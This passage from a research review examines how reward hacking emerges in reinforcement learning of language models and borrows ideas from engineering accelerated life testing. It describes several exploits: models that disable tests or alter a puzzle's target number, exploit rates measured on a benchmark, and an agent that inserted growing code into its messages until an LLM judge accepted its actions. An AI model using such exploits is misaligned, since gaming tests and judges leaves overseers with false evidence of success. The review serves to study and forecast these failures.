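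The simulator, fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, forecast the onset of hacking for eight recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median onset differed from the real one by an average of 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of the same recipe were off by 23.5%, because the onset varies so much between runs. The simulator also ranked the recipes well, with a correlation of 0.85.

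One of the eight recipes makes both methods look better than they are. Both had zero error on it, presumably because the researchers assign the last training step to any run in which hacking never takes over. Without this recipe, the simulator is still more accurate, with an error of 12.9% against 26.9% for the five real runs. But it was hardly better than the five real runs at predicting how soon the earliest fifth of runs would start hacking, which matters to a developer who wants to stop in time.

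The researchers also used the simulator to pick four promising orders for the training prompts. In real runs, hacking began 97% later with these than with four ordinary orders. One of the ordinary orders put the most hackable prompts first, which probably exaggerates the improvement. Starting with easy prompts made hacking begin earlier, perhaps because it left the hard prompts, where correct answers are rare, until the end. This fits Lyu and colleagues' result on hard problems. Hacking also began earlier with more rollouts per prompt, as expected from the sampling arithmetic.

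A mistake that is common at the start of training doesn't necessarily become more common. Among programs that passed only the examples in the prompt, many were ordinary failed attempts, and far fewer had the expected outputs written into the code, but the hard-coded programs eventually dominated. The simulator's results also linked these programs to the prompts where rewarding a hack most encouraged hacking on other prompts. Simple growth equations for a single exploit leave out this effect.

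The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours and one full run of the larger model took about 49, so the method can save compute once a developer wants to compare three or more recipes. The test covers a single model family, and the reference and target runs used the same pool of prompts. The simulator cannot learn about an exploit that never appears in the reference runs, which is a serious limit for capability-gated failures.

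SimHack and the exposure study don't conflict over how much the starting policy matters, because the exposure study compares strings that compete within one run, while SimHack compares whole runs under different recipes.

### The same flaw with different starting policies

Earlier training can determine whether an exploit is common enough for reinforcement learning to find. In Countdown-Code, a small share of cheating examples led Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to cheat on nearly every puzzle. When Khalifa and colleagues removed those examples and repeated the same training, cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly. The test was equally easy to tamper with in both cases, so attacking the objective would have shown the same risk for both training runs.

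They also varied the share of cheating examples while keeping the total at 2,000. All three small models began to cheat earlier with 10% or 20% cheating examples than with 5%. Llama 3.2 3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time at all three shares, but Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at about 19% with 5% cheating examples and at roughly half with 10% or 20%. The starting rate of cheating can therefore change how much some models end up cheating, while in others it changes only when they begin.

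The models also cheated in different ways. A 3-billion-parameter model that learned to cheat without examples changed the puzzle's target number every time it cheated. The 7-billion-parameter model that had seen examples almost always disabled the test. Both models could have used either method. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the examples taught a particular method, though the difference in model size could also have contributed.

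Reinforcement learning is associated with more exploitation in larger models too. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that could be done honestly but also offered shortcuts. Two of them, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share an architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples, whereas it made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%).

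Thaman cautions that the two models differ in everything that happened after pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning. The base model isn't among the 13 models tested either, so training may have strengthened exploits that the base model already used occasionally. The overall gap is safer to rely on than the breakdown by type of task. The design implies roughly 70 observations per type, so a single exploit would give a rate above 1%, yet the reported rates for V3 range from 0.4% to 0.8%.

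When Thaman made the honest work harder but left the shortcuts unchanged, the exploit rates rose to 3.9% for V3 and 22.3% for R1-Zero. Two Claude models that had used no exploits on the standard tasks used them in 1% to 2% of the harder ones. These rates are for finished models, but they fit the pattern in training runs, where exploits spread when honest work rarely succeeds.

### False alarms

A search produces a false alarm when it finds an exploit that the planned training run would never adopt. In the exposure study, for example, a tester would flag the accurate verifier for accepting a lone bracket on 63% of problems. But in a full run against that verifier, a policy without seeded examples produced nonsense answers of any kind only five times in 76,800 responses, and it exploited none of them.

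Models that are told to cheat often produce false alarms, meaning exploits that reinforcement learning would not learn, because the instruction raises their propensity to cheat from almost zero to nearly one. Similarly, a model is much more likely to discover an exploit if its prompt includes a published exploit strategy or if it was previously trained on documents about exploits.

An exploit that search finds but reinforcement learning does not learn is a false alarm only for that particular policy and run. A later run with the same objective could learn the exploit if the next batch of fine-tuning data contained fifty examples of cheating, or if a stronger model found the exploit by itself.

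### Exploits that training builds in stages

Search can also make the opposite error and miss an exploit that training reaches through rewarded intermediate actions. Suppose an exploit needs four actions, and the policy takes each one independently in 1 of 100 rollouts. All four occur together once in 100 million rollouts, so at 1,024 rollouts per training step, the complete exploit would take about 100,000 training steps to appear. But if each action raises the reward by itself, each appears about ten times per training step and starts becoming more frequent immediately. At the pace in the table above, a policy that learned the four actions one after another would need only about 400 training steps.

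An evolutionary or tree search can climb in the same way, but an attacker with three attempts per round has little opportunity to. Testers may also discard the partial steps because none of them is a working exploit. An answer that gains a little reward by being slightly too long looks harmless, but it may be the start of a climb. The padding grew this way in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, where the verifier gave partial credit for each set of cited features and the policy cited more and more of them over training.

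Training on Gaia2 produced a more elaborate example. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tasks in a simulated smartphone, where an agent sends messages, edits a calendar and orders taxis. A verifier compares each state-changing action with a reference solution. Details such as an email's identifier must match exactly, while a language model judges whether free text, such as the body of a message, is equivalent. The verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 runs, and 99% of the runs it accepted were correct.

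During reinforcement learning, an agent learned to exploit the language-model judge by putting code into its text. The code became increasingly complex until it overwhelmed the judge, which then accepted the agent's actions. This growing complexity suggests that simpler versions had already earned some reward. Froger and colleagues stopped the exploit by adding a check on the style of the text. A judge's high score on hand-labeled runs gives little protection against this kind of exploit, because agents don't write such messages until training pushes them to.

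### What to measure before a training run

To predict whether a policy will learn an exploit, a developer should combine the size of the flaw, the chance that the policy will sample the exploit, and the training recipe. Attacks with extra access are a good way to find candidate exploits. For each candidate, the developer can measure how much reward it earns on the training tasks and subtract what the policy's ordinary attempts earn there. The difference is largest on tasks the policy seldom solves.

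The developer has to estimate the chance of sampling an exploit from the policy that will be trained, on the same tasks and without hints. How reassuring a count of zero is depends on how many rollouts the training run will have. If an exploit is absent from 4,000 samples, its propensity is below about one in 1,300, with 95% confidence. In a run of 300 steps with 256 rollouts each, it would appear at most about 58 times, well below the 234 to 804 rewarded uses that preceded each exploit in the main runs of Lyu and colleagues. In a run of 1,000 steps with 1,024 rollouts each, the same bound allows about 770 appearances, which is within that range, so the developer would need far more samples to rule the exploit out.

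When an exploit is a fixed string, the developer can calculate the probability the model assigns to it instead of counting samples. Lyu and colleagues found that this probability predicted exploitation about as well. It is less useful for agents, which can carry out the same exploit through many different sequences of actions.

The training recipe determines how many chances an exploit gets and how much each success counts. A recipe is riskier if it uses many rollouts, long runs or hard prompts, or if it leaves the hard prompts until last. If the developer can afford several runs of a smaller model, a simulator such as SimHack can compare recipes. Otherwise, a pilot run will show whether partial steps are earning reward and whether the reward has reached its ceiling. A short pilot can still miss late failures. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the verifier's rewards went wrong at step 450,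 so a 300-step pilot would have missed the problem.

These measurements may not apply to a stronger model. Lyu and colleagues tested a single 1.5-billion-parameter policy, and the larger model in SimHack started from its own sampled rates, not the smaller model's. A reasoning model that understands its verifier may use an exploit in one out of ten rollouts, while a weaker model would use the same exploit in one out of ten million. At 1,024 rollouts per step, the stronger model would use it about 100 times in the first step of training.

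## What accelerated life testing in engineering can and cannot lend

Engineers often have to vouch for a product for much longer than they can test it. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a communications satellite, whose builders may have eight months to test components that must then work for 10 or 15 years. They test the components under harsher conditions than they will face in service and calculate from the results how long they should last. Developers have a similar problem when they test an objective before the stronger optimizer exists, and engineers have decades of experience with how extrapolations from tests like these go wrong.

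### Three kinds of test

In an *accelerated life test*, engineers run samples of a product under more stress than it will meet in use, such as a higher temperature or voltage, and record when they fail. They then fit a model that links stress to lifetime and use it to estimate lifetime under normal conditions. The simplest version only raises the rate of use. In an example from Escobar and Meeker, a washing machine bearing has a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. At 112 loads a week, the median life would be about 10 months, provided that wear depends only on the number of loads.

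In a *highly accelerated life test*, engineers raise heat and vibration until something breaks, find the cause and change the design, much as the attack-and-repair loops do with verifiers. Despite its name, the test doesn't estimate a lifetime. *Reliability Growth* (2015), a National Research Council report on US defense systems, says the results are not meant for assessing reliability, because the tests are short and the stresses extreme. Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos list predicting a product's life from such a test as a common mistake in the field.

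An *ultimate-load test* checks a structure against a set margin. Aircraft designers multiply the limit load, the greatest load they expect in service, by a safety factor. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets this factor at 1.5 for transport airplanes unless another rule specifies otherwise, so a part with a limit load of 100 tonnes must hold 150 tonnes. SKYbrary's *Ultimate Load* states that the part must usually do so for at least three seconds without failing. A *proof test* applies a smaller overload to the actual unit that will go into service, so it must not damage the unit.

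### From hours of heat to years of use

Heat speeds up many of the chemical processes that make electronics fail. The Arrhenius relationship, which the chemist Svante Arrhenius found by observation in the late 1800s, describes how a reaction's rate depends on temperature. It gives the acceleration factor, the number of hours of normal use that one hour of testing stands for:

AF = exp[11,605 × E × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

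Both temperatures are in kelvins. E is the activation energy in electronvolts (eV), roughly the energy barrier that the reaction has to overcome.

Suppose a chip will run at 55 °C (328.15 K) and engineers test it at 125 °C (398.15 K). The reciprocals of the two kelvin temperatures differ by about 0.000536, and multiplying that difference by 11,605 gives 6.22. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, the acceleration factor is e^(0.7 × 6.22), or about 78, so 1,000 hours of testing are equivalent to about nine years of use. With 0.5 eV, the factor is about 22, and the same test is equivalent to about two and a half years.

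A test at one temperature can't determine the activation energy. Engineers have to know it from experience with the same kind of failure or estimate it by testing at several temperatures. In one case from Escobar and Meeker, an electronic device was meant to run at 10 °C. None of 30 units failed at that temperature, while 10 of 100 failed at 40 °C, 9 of 20 at 60 °C and 14 of 15 at 80 °C. From the 10 °C results alone, engineers could conclude only that fewer than about 10% of such devices would fail within the length of the test. The failures at the three higher temperatures let them fit a curve and extend it to 10 °C.

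Escobar and Meeker cite a warning from R. A. Evans, who wrote about reliability testing, that acceleration factors of 10 "are not unreasonable" but that much larger ones "tend to be figments of the imagination". By that standard, a factor of 78 needs very good evidence about the failure mechanism.

### Where the conversion breaks down

The calculation is valid only if the same mechanism causes failure at both stresses and the engineers know the law that links the two stresses. Meeker and Escobar (1998), in *Pitfalls of accelerated testing*, say the calculation needs an appropriate model with a physical basis, and warn that extrapolation has many dangerous pitfalls.

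High stress can introduce a new failure mechanism. In a test of light-emitting diodes that Escobar and Meeker describe, a different kind of failure appeared at the highest combination of temperature and current. When engineers included those results, they got physically impossible estimates of life in normal use, so they excluded the results from the final analysis.

High stress can also hide a mechanism that matters in use, as Liley (2015), in *An Overview of Accelerated Life Testing*, points out. Suppose the chip above can fail in two ways, with these invented values:

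| Mechanism | Activation energy | Life at 125 °C | Life at 55 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 eV | 1,000 hours | 8.9 years |
| B | 0.3 eV | 3,000 hours | 2.2 years |

At 125 °C, every chip fails through mechanism A long before mechanism B could appear. The engineers measure A accurately and predict a lifetime of almost nine years, but the chips fail through B after about two years.

The choice of model can matter more than the data. Escobar and Meeker report a test of springs in which engineers had to assume how the length of each compression affects life. Under the usual assumption, they estimated that 10% of springs would fail within 900 million compressions. Under a less plausible assumption that the data couldn't rule out, the estimate was 84 million. A confidence interval calculated under either assumption doesn't include the uncertainty about which one is right.

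More stress doesn't always cause more failures. In the trade magazine article *Wrong Method*, Porter describes valves that failed at a particular temperature but worked well at any higher or lower one. Porter recommends applying all the stresses together in random combinations, since engineers can't guess which combination will cause a failure.

An accelerated test that produces no failures can lead to an especially expensive mistake. In *Achieving Product Reliability*, Meeker (2021) describes how General Electric stopped accelerated tests of a new refrigerator compressor after a year without a failure. By 1987, more than a million were in service. The first failed after a year and a half, virtually all of them would have failed early, and replacing them cost more than $450 million. Since nearly every compressor was going to fail early, bad luck in choosing the test units is unlikely to explain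 the test result. The tests probably didn't speed up the mechanism that caused the failures, or sped it up less than the company assumed.

Sandia National Laboratories' *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* (2015) raises the same concern about claims that a few units demonstrated a product's reliability by surviving one very high stress. Such claims depend on an assumed relationship between stress and failure, which may be uncertain.

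### Treating an objective as the product

We could apply accelerated life testing to objectives by treating optimization budget or access as the stress, and the budget at which the first exploit appears as the objective's lifetime. For example, testers could give an attacker the verifier's code, count its attempts until the first exploit, and use that count to estimate how many attempts it would need without the code.

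Speeding up use, as in the washing machine test, works well if the policy stays fixed and each draw is independent. An exploit with probability p then takes 1/p draws on average to appear, whether the draws happen in one afternoon or over a year. Engineers call the equivalent condition *reciprocity*, and it fails if faster use changes the product. A toaster, for example, must cool down between test cycles, or the accumulated heat will change how many cycles it lasts. Reinforcement learning also breaks reciprocity, because each rewarded exploit changes the policy that makes the next attempt. An attacker's memory of earlier attempts breaks it too.

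Converting results from one level of access to another is much less reliable. In the hardening experiments by Zeng and colleagues, reading the verifier's code multiplied Claude Opus 5's success rate by 1.4 on the original Terminal Bench tasks and by 5.2 on the hardened ones. On the hardened KernelBench tasks, where no attempt succeeded without the code, the factor was at least about 40. The model and the kind of access were the same each time, so a factor measured on one set of tasks would have given badly wrong forecasts for another.

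Two results in AI come closer to the law engineers need. In the judge-exploitation experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the number of training steps before an exploit took hold was roughly inversely proportional to how often the judge rewarded it at the start. The researchers raised those frequencies artificially, which makes the experiment resemble an accelerated life test. A string rewarded 1.9 times per step took hold within 300 steps. At the policy's natural rate of fewer than 0.03 nonsense answers per step, the same relationship would put the onset more than 60 times later. That is well beyond Evans's factor of 10, and the evidence comes from only 12 exploits and one small model.

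Snell and colleagues' emergence law also resembles an accelerated life test, with fine-tuning data as the stress, but they tested it only on ordinary abilities. No established law of this kind covers exploits across different systems, and even the direction of the trend varies between them. The National Research Council regards accelerated life testing as a technique for hardware only, and finds it most useful when one kind of failure is dominant and depends on a single type of stress. But a verifier can fail in dozens of ways, and a new model may have more skill, more persistence and new tools at once.

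### Why optimizers differ from heat

An accelerated life test uses harsher conditions than the product will face in use. A failure mechanism that appears only under high stress causes a false alarm or spoils the lifetime estimate, but customers won't encounter it. A developer who tests an objective with a weaker optimizer reasons in the opposite direction, from mild conditions to harsh ones, so a failure mechanism that appears only under stronger optimization will appear after deployment rather than during the test.

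Extra access and trained exploiters can partly reverse this by making some test conditions harsher than those in deployment, although the attacker may still be less skilled than the future system.

Heating a chip also doesn't give it new parts, whereas an agent can gain permission to write to a database and then alter its ratings. No amount of pressure on the earlier system, without that permission, could have produced this failure. If the LED engineers had tested only at moderate temperatures, a better curve fit wouldn't have revealed the new failure at the highest one.

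Heat and gusts also aren't directed at weak points. A weak joint may fail first, but its weakness doesn't make a gust more likely to strike it. An optimizer concentrates on weaknesses, and after one is repaired it moves on to the next, as the KernelBench attacker did through five successive fixes. A closer comparison is testing a lock against burglars, for which locksmiths have no acceleration factor.

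An advocate of the engineering approach could defend it for best-of-n with a known policy, because this fixed search is a physical process with measurable rates and the arithmetic is exact. Measured rates help less when the optimizer learns or reasons about the verifier, since they then change in response to what the optimizer finds.

### A stress test for repeated prompts

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) borrows more modestly from engineering. The method repeatedly gives a language model the same or slightly altered prompts and counts unsafe or incoherent responses. It stresses the model by changing the prompt and the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The test is "accelerated" in the sense that it gathers evidence about rare failures faster, and Broadwater doesn't assume that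 models wear out.

The main comparison uses about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. A short test samples three responses per prompt at temperature zero, roughly as ordinary benchmarks do, and a longer test samples many more at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. Models with similar scores on the short test could have substantially different failure rates on the longer one. This is unsurprising, since three responses will usually miss a failure that occurs 5% of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), which uses the same method, reports that failures occurred intermittently even at conservative settings.

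Broadwater measures the failure rate separately at each temperature, so the method doesn't need a law to convert one rate into another. Such a law exists for a single choice of word and has the same form as the Arrhenius relationship. The probability ratio of two candidate words is e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is the difference between the model's raw scores for them and T is the sampling temperature. If the worse of two words has a probability of one in 1,000 at T = 1, it has a probability of about one in a million at T = 0.5, an acceleration factor of 1,000. If it starts at one in 10, the factor is only about eight. Testers therefore can't use one acceleration factor for every kind of failure, just as they can't use one activation energy.

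Raising the sampling temperature also doesn't open an execution gate. More randomness can expose a model's occasional lapses, but it may make an exploit that needs 200 correct words in a row less likely. Broadwater's method is therefore good for measuring how often an existing model fails under repeated use. It wasn't designed to predict what a more skilled model will do, and Broadwater doesn't claim it can.

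### Stating a margin

The most useful practice to borrow may be testing beyond the intended load and reporting by how much. A developer who plans to use best-of-1,000 can test the objective at best-of-10,000, or let attackers read a verifier that the deployed agent won't see.

The factor of 1.5 doesn't transfer, though. Aircraft designers can measure loads, and regulations require them to validate their load calculations with flight measurements unless they can show that their methods are reliable. Optimization budget, unlike load, also has no natural unit, so a margin on an objective is meaningless unless its unit is stated. Going from 1,000 draws to 1,500 raises the chance of finding a one-in-a-million exploit on a task from 0.10% to just 0.15%. If the developer instead multiplies the KL divergence, as given by the usual formula, by 1.5, the divergence rises from 5.9 to 8.9 nats, which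 takes about 19,000 draws.

Engineers also calculate each margin for one load condition, one location on a part and one mode of failure, as explained in *Stressing Structure*, an article in the aircraft builders' magazine Kitplanes. A developer could similarly report that no attacker with access to the verifier's code altered the test files in 10 times the planned number of attempts. That margin would not cover solutions copied from the internet, and it would no longer apply once the agent had a more capable model or a new tool.

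Aviation rules also distinguish between damage and collapse. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a rotorcraft's structure to support the limit load without permanent deformation and the higher ultimate load without failure. Developers could similarly set two standards. At the planned budget, the intended value shouldn't fall at all. At 10 times that budget, some loss of quality might be acceptable, but an exploit that deletes a customer's data would not be.

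### Continuing until something breaks

Testing to failure provides information that a pass does not. Suppose two objectives survive the planned 1,000 draws per task. If testers continue, they might find the first exploit in one after 2,000 draws and in the other after 500,000. The objective that failed after 2,000 draws has little margin against a stronger optimizer, and the testers now have an exploit they can study.

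A motor test in Meeker's talk shows how this can be useful. Engineers ran 66 motors almost continuously for six months, with each month representing three and a half years of use. Seven motors failed because of their bearings and seven because of a plastic part that nobody had expected to be a problem. The engineers discovered the plastic failures, which were easy to eliminate, because they had run the motors long enough.

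However, a single test gives a poor estimate of where an objective breaks. If an exploit has the same small probability p of appearing in every draw, 90% of searches will first find it between about 0.05/p and 3/p draws, a nearly 60-fold range. Testers therefore need to repeat the search many times before basing a margin on where the objective broke.

They also need to check whether each failure could occur in practice. Escobar and Meeker mention engineers who made a costly effort to remove a failure that only extreme stress could cause. An exploit that relies on a secret key in the verifier's code may be similar if the deployed agent cannot get the code.

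When nothing breaks, engineers can sometimes measure *degradation*, such as a slow rise in a battery's electrical resistance, and estimate when it will reach the level that counts as failure. The National Research Council notes that this often yields more information from the same number of units. Testers can similarly measure how many steps of a known exploit an agent completes or how close a query comes to producing a failure. But some products show no degradation before they fail, and an exploit that depends on a single insight may also give no warning.
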